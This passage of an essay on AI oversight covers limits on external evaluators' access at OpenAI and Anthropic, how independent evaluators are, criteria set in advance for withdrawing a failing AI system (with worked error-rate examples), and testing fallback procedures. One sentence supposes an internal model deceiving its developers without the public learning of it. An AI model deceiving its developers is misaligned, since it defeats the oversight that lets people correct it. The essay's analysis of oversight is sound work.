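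OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In December, Nightingale researchers said the limits on Apollo's access could keep it from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

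The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because customers can't observe those models either. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. But if Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers, the public might not learn of it from Transluce's report.

Assessors can also become too close to the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority to restrain Anthropic. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

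I think the objection about authority is stronger than the one about friendships. METR can disclose its ties and Anthropic's redactions so that readers can judge its conclusions accordingly, but it can't compel Anthropic to withdraw a model. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Both companies made a related promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its program as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If he is right, a company can keep the pledge with a short pilot whose limits it sets itself.

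### Deciding in advance when to stop

An organization with good evidence of failure may still put off a decision. It can make delay harder by writing down, before launch, which results will lead it to withdraw the system, who will check them and who will decide.

Experiments on failing projects give some support to this approach. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) tested ways to reduce people's commitment to a losing course of action. Setting minimum targets in advance helped, as did judging people by how they made decisions instead of by the results. But the decisions were simulated, and a manager whose career depends on a system has more reason than a participant to explain away a missed target. Guenzel found that companies were more likely to sell overpriced acquisitions after the chief executive changed, which suggests giving the decision to withdraw a system to someone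 who didn't choose it.

Withdrawal criteria have to allow for chance. Suppose an agency checks 500 decisions a month and will withdraw its system if it finds four or more serious errors. An acceptable system that averages one serious error per 500 decisions would fail this test in about 2 percent of months, which gives it about a 20 percent chance of being withdrawn within a year. A bad system that makes five times as many errors would fail in about 73 percent of months.

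The agency can avoid most false alarms by checking another 500 decisions when a sample fails, and withdrawing the system only if the second sample fails too. The acceptable system's risk of withdrawal then falls to about 0.4 percent a year. The bad system would still have a 90 percent chance of being withdrawn within three months. If a system can cause irreversible harm, the agency should suspend it while checking the second sample.

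A threshold should also account for what would replace the system. Chappidi and Singh point out that abandonment can be a bad choice when a system is well designed and offers real benefits. If caseworkers make eight serious errors per 500 decisions without the program, withdrawing it after four errors in 500 decisions would make things worse. A comparison group would provide the caseworkers' error rate.

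Even clear criteria can fail if the people who run the system control the evidence. Robodebt's officials never had the law firm finalize its damaging draft opinion. A rule that required them to stop after a final opinion would have given them another reason to leave it as a draft.

### Testing the fallback

Managers are more likely to follow a withdrawal rule if they know how the work will continue without the AI. A fallback procedure should specify who takes over, which records they need and how much work they can handle. Even with a written plan, employees may have forgotten how to do the job or may need data that only the AI supplier holds. An organization can find such problems by running part of its work without the system for a day every few months.

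Denver's airport shows how much a fallback can matter. Its automated baggage system worked so badly that the airport opened 16 months late, in February 1995. *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) describes how managers recognized the problem, reexamined their plan, looked for an alternative and then carried out an exit. The alternative was a conventional baggage system, which the city decided to build after bringing in outside consultants. One case can't prove that the fallback made the retreat possible, but the airport probably couldn't have opened without some way to move bags.

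The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely. It also calls for mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and for clearly assigned responsibility for doing so. It doesn't specify how often to test the fallback or how many errors should trigger a withdrawal, so an organization could follow the guide and still set a threshold that its system would never reach.

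Fallbacks cost money even if nobody needs them. In the earlier example with high switching costs, keeping the bad system lost 1 million and leaving lost 1.5 million. If a fallback cost 0.2 million to maintain and reduced the switching cost by 1 million, leaving would lose only 0.7 million and become the better choice. But if the system never failed, the organization would lose the 0.2 million, and its employees would work more slowly on practice days than they could have with the AI.
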